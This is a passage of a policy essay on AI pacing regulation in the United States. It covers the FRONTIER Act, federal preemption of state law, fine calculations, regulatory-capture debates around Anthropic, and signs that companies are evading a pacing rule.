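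### Federal law and the states

Only a law could impose a speed on a company that refused to accept one. As of December 2026, the United States has several proposals but no such law. An executive order in June asked companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to new models. *Free to Build* (AI Central, 2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed for 90 days, and that the administration shelved it after lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

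Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed private organisations to judge whether their safety plans are adequate, and it would let the government impose emergency restrictions when a catastrophe is imminent. The act would cover risks from models that companies use only internally, but it does not set a speed for AI development. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants the government to review the most advanced models itself.

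Amodei goes further in his November outline and wants the government to be able to stop a training run as well as a release. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes this as close to a licence to train, since the government would not need to show that the danger was imminent. Amodei has not named a sponsor or published a bill, but Senator Sanders and Congressman Casar have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until Congress had passed comprehensive rules.

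Much of the argument in Congress is about *preemption*, the power of federal law to override state law. In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, while letting them regulate how people use the models. Supporters say companies can't follow 50 different sets of rules. But pacing rules apply to development, so a state that could regulate only the use of AI could not slow its development. The FRONTIER Act would override state law more selectively.

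Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. But the draft bill Anthropic promoted in October would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After critics pointed out that this could weaken a California law Anthropic had supported, a member of Anthropic's policy staff said the company would change the wording.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but President Trump opposes a slowdown, and they would need two-thirds of each house to override his veto. A strong pacing law therefore probably depends on his changing his mind. He could do so, since his administration had preferred to leave AI companies alone but then issued the June order, reportedly in part because of what Claude Mythos could do.

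Few existing laws can delay a frontier model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but the state can't use it to hold back a model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic earns that much in about eight minutes. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that breaks the EU's AI Act, and can fine the developer for refusing. That could keep the model out of Europe, but the company could still train it in America and use it for research. The EU's code of practice also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it doesn't define the term.

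A fine has to be much larger to change a frontier company's behaviour. Suppose that breaking a rule saves a company $2.6 billion, which is the earlier estimate of what a six-week delay could cost Anthropic in a quarter. If the company has a 25% chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed

$2.6 billion / 0.25 = $10.4 billion

to make cheating unprofitable. If evaluators raised the chance to 90%, a fine of $2.9 billion would be enough. A regulator could also take away the benefit directly, by forbidding the company to use or sell the model it had trained too early.

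Courts can punish carelessness even where no law governs the pace of AI development. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they followed every regulation. But lawsuits usually come after the damage, so they are a poor way to enforce a chosen speed.

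### Would the rules serve the companies?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear as part of a strategy of *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. He blamed the company for state rules that he said were damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

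Exemptions protect small start-ups, but not a company that is about to challenge the leaders. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic, which has just raised $81 billion, can afford government tests, an embedded evaluator and a 60-to-90-day wait, while a challenger would have to meet the same costs with much less money. But the evaluators are cheap. The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. Six evaluators at $1 million each would add less than 0.2% to that annual spending. Waiting costs more, but if only models that advance the frontier had to wait, the rule would mostly hold back the leader and so help its challengers.

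A shortage of inspectors would be a more serious barrier. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, Amuse on X imagines a city where only three firms qualify to inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months, and warns that Congress is writing a similar bottleneck into AI law. The leading companies could make a shortage worse by barring evaluators from working inside more than one company at a time, which they have discussed. The FRONTIER Act would have a government watchdog study the supply of inspectors each year, but Congress may also need to pay for training more of them.

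Some critics worry more about the regulator than about the companies. The technology analyst Ben Thompson thought Amodei's September plan was mostly suited to political control of AI. Amodei now asks for a defined administrative process, so that officials can't make arbitrary decisions in secret. That process is necessary, but a regulator that blocks a model should also have to publish its reasons and defend them in court within weeks. The model could stay blocked in the meantime, because a company can recover from a few lost weeks more easily than the public can from a catastrophe.

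Others think the proposals are too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, says that nothing in Amodei's outline would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warn that companies could continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval", because nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. Amodei's capability thresholds depend on such judgments, though he could answer that his waiting period does not.

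Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, likes much of the essay but doubts Anthropic will act on it. Common Dreams quotes his complaint that the company has supported only one federal bill, the October draft, which contained none of the essay's sensible proposals. Amodei says passing as much of his outline as possible will be one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests testing this by writing the strong bill the essay describes and asking whether Anthropic supports it.

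The October draft also counts against Sacks's claim that Anthropic wants strict rules in order to crush its competitors, because the bill Anthropic promoted was lenient and would have restricted Anthropic itself very little. Regulatory capture can produce either weak rules or rules that only the largest companies can survive, but the evidence so far points more towards weak rules.

### Signs that a pacing rule is failing

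Companies might relabel capabilities research as safety research. One sign would be a sudden jump in a company's safety budget when the rule took effect, without a matching increase in published safety work. If its models, including unreleased ones, also kept improving at the old rate, evaluators should examine its largest safety projects. The company might have an innocent explanation, such as a discovery that made its remaining research more productive, but it should be able to show evaluators that discovery.

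Development might also move to places the rule doesn't reach. Regulators should look for researchers leaving for the same overseas laboratory, frontier companies renting chips through foreign partners, and firms that stop growing just below a legal threshold. The FRONTIER Act would count affiliated companies together, making it harder for a developer to escape the rule by splitting into smaller companies. But a company could still pay an independent firm to do the restricted research and then license the results. If a small firm with little computing power suddenly produced a frontier model, a regulator should ask who paid for the work and who was using it.

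Companies or regulators might raise thresholds as models reach them. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mowshowitz reports that Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from METR's November findings that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions in METR's report, has promised to explain where the company stands against its policy. It would be a bad sign if Anthropic responded by redefining the threshold. New evidence can justify a higher limit, but a company that has just reached the old one should not judge that evidence itself.
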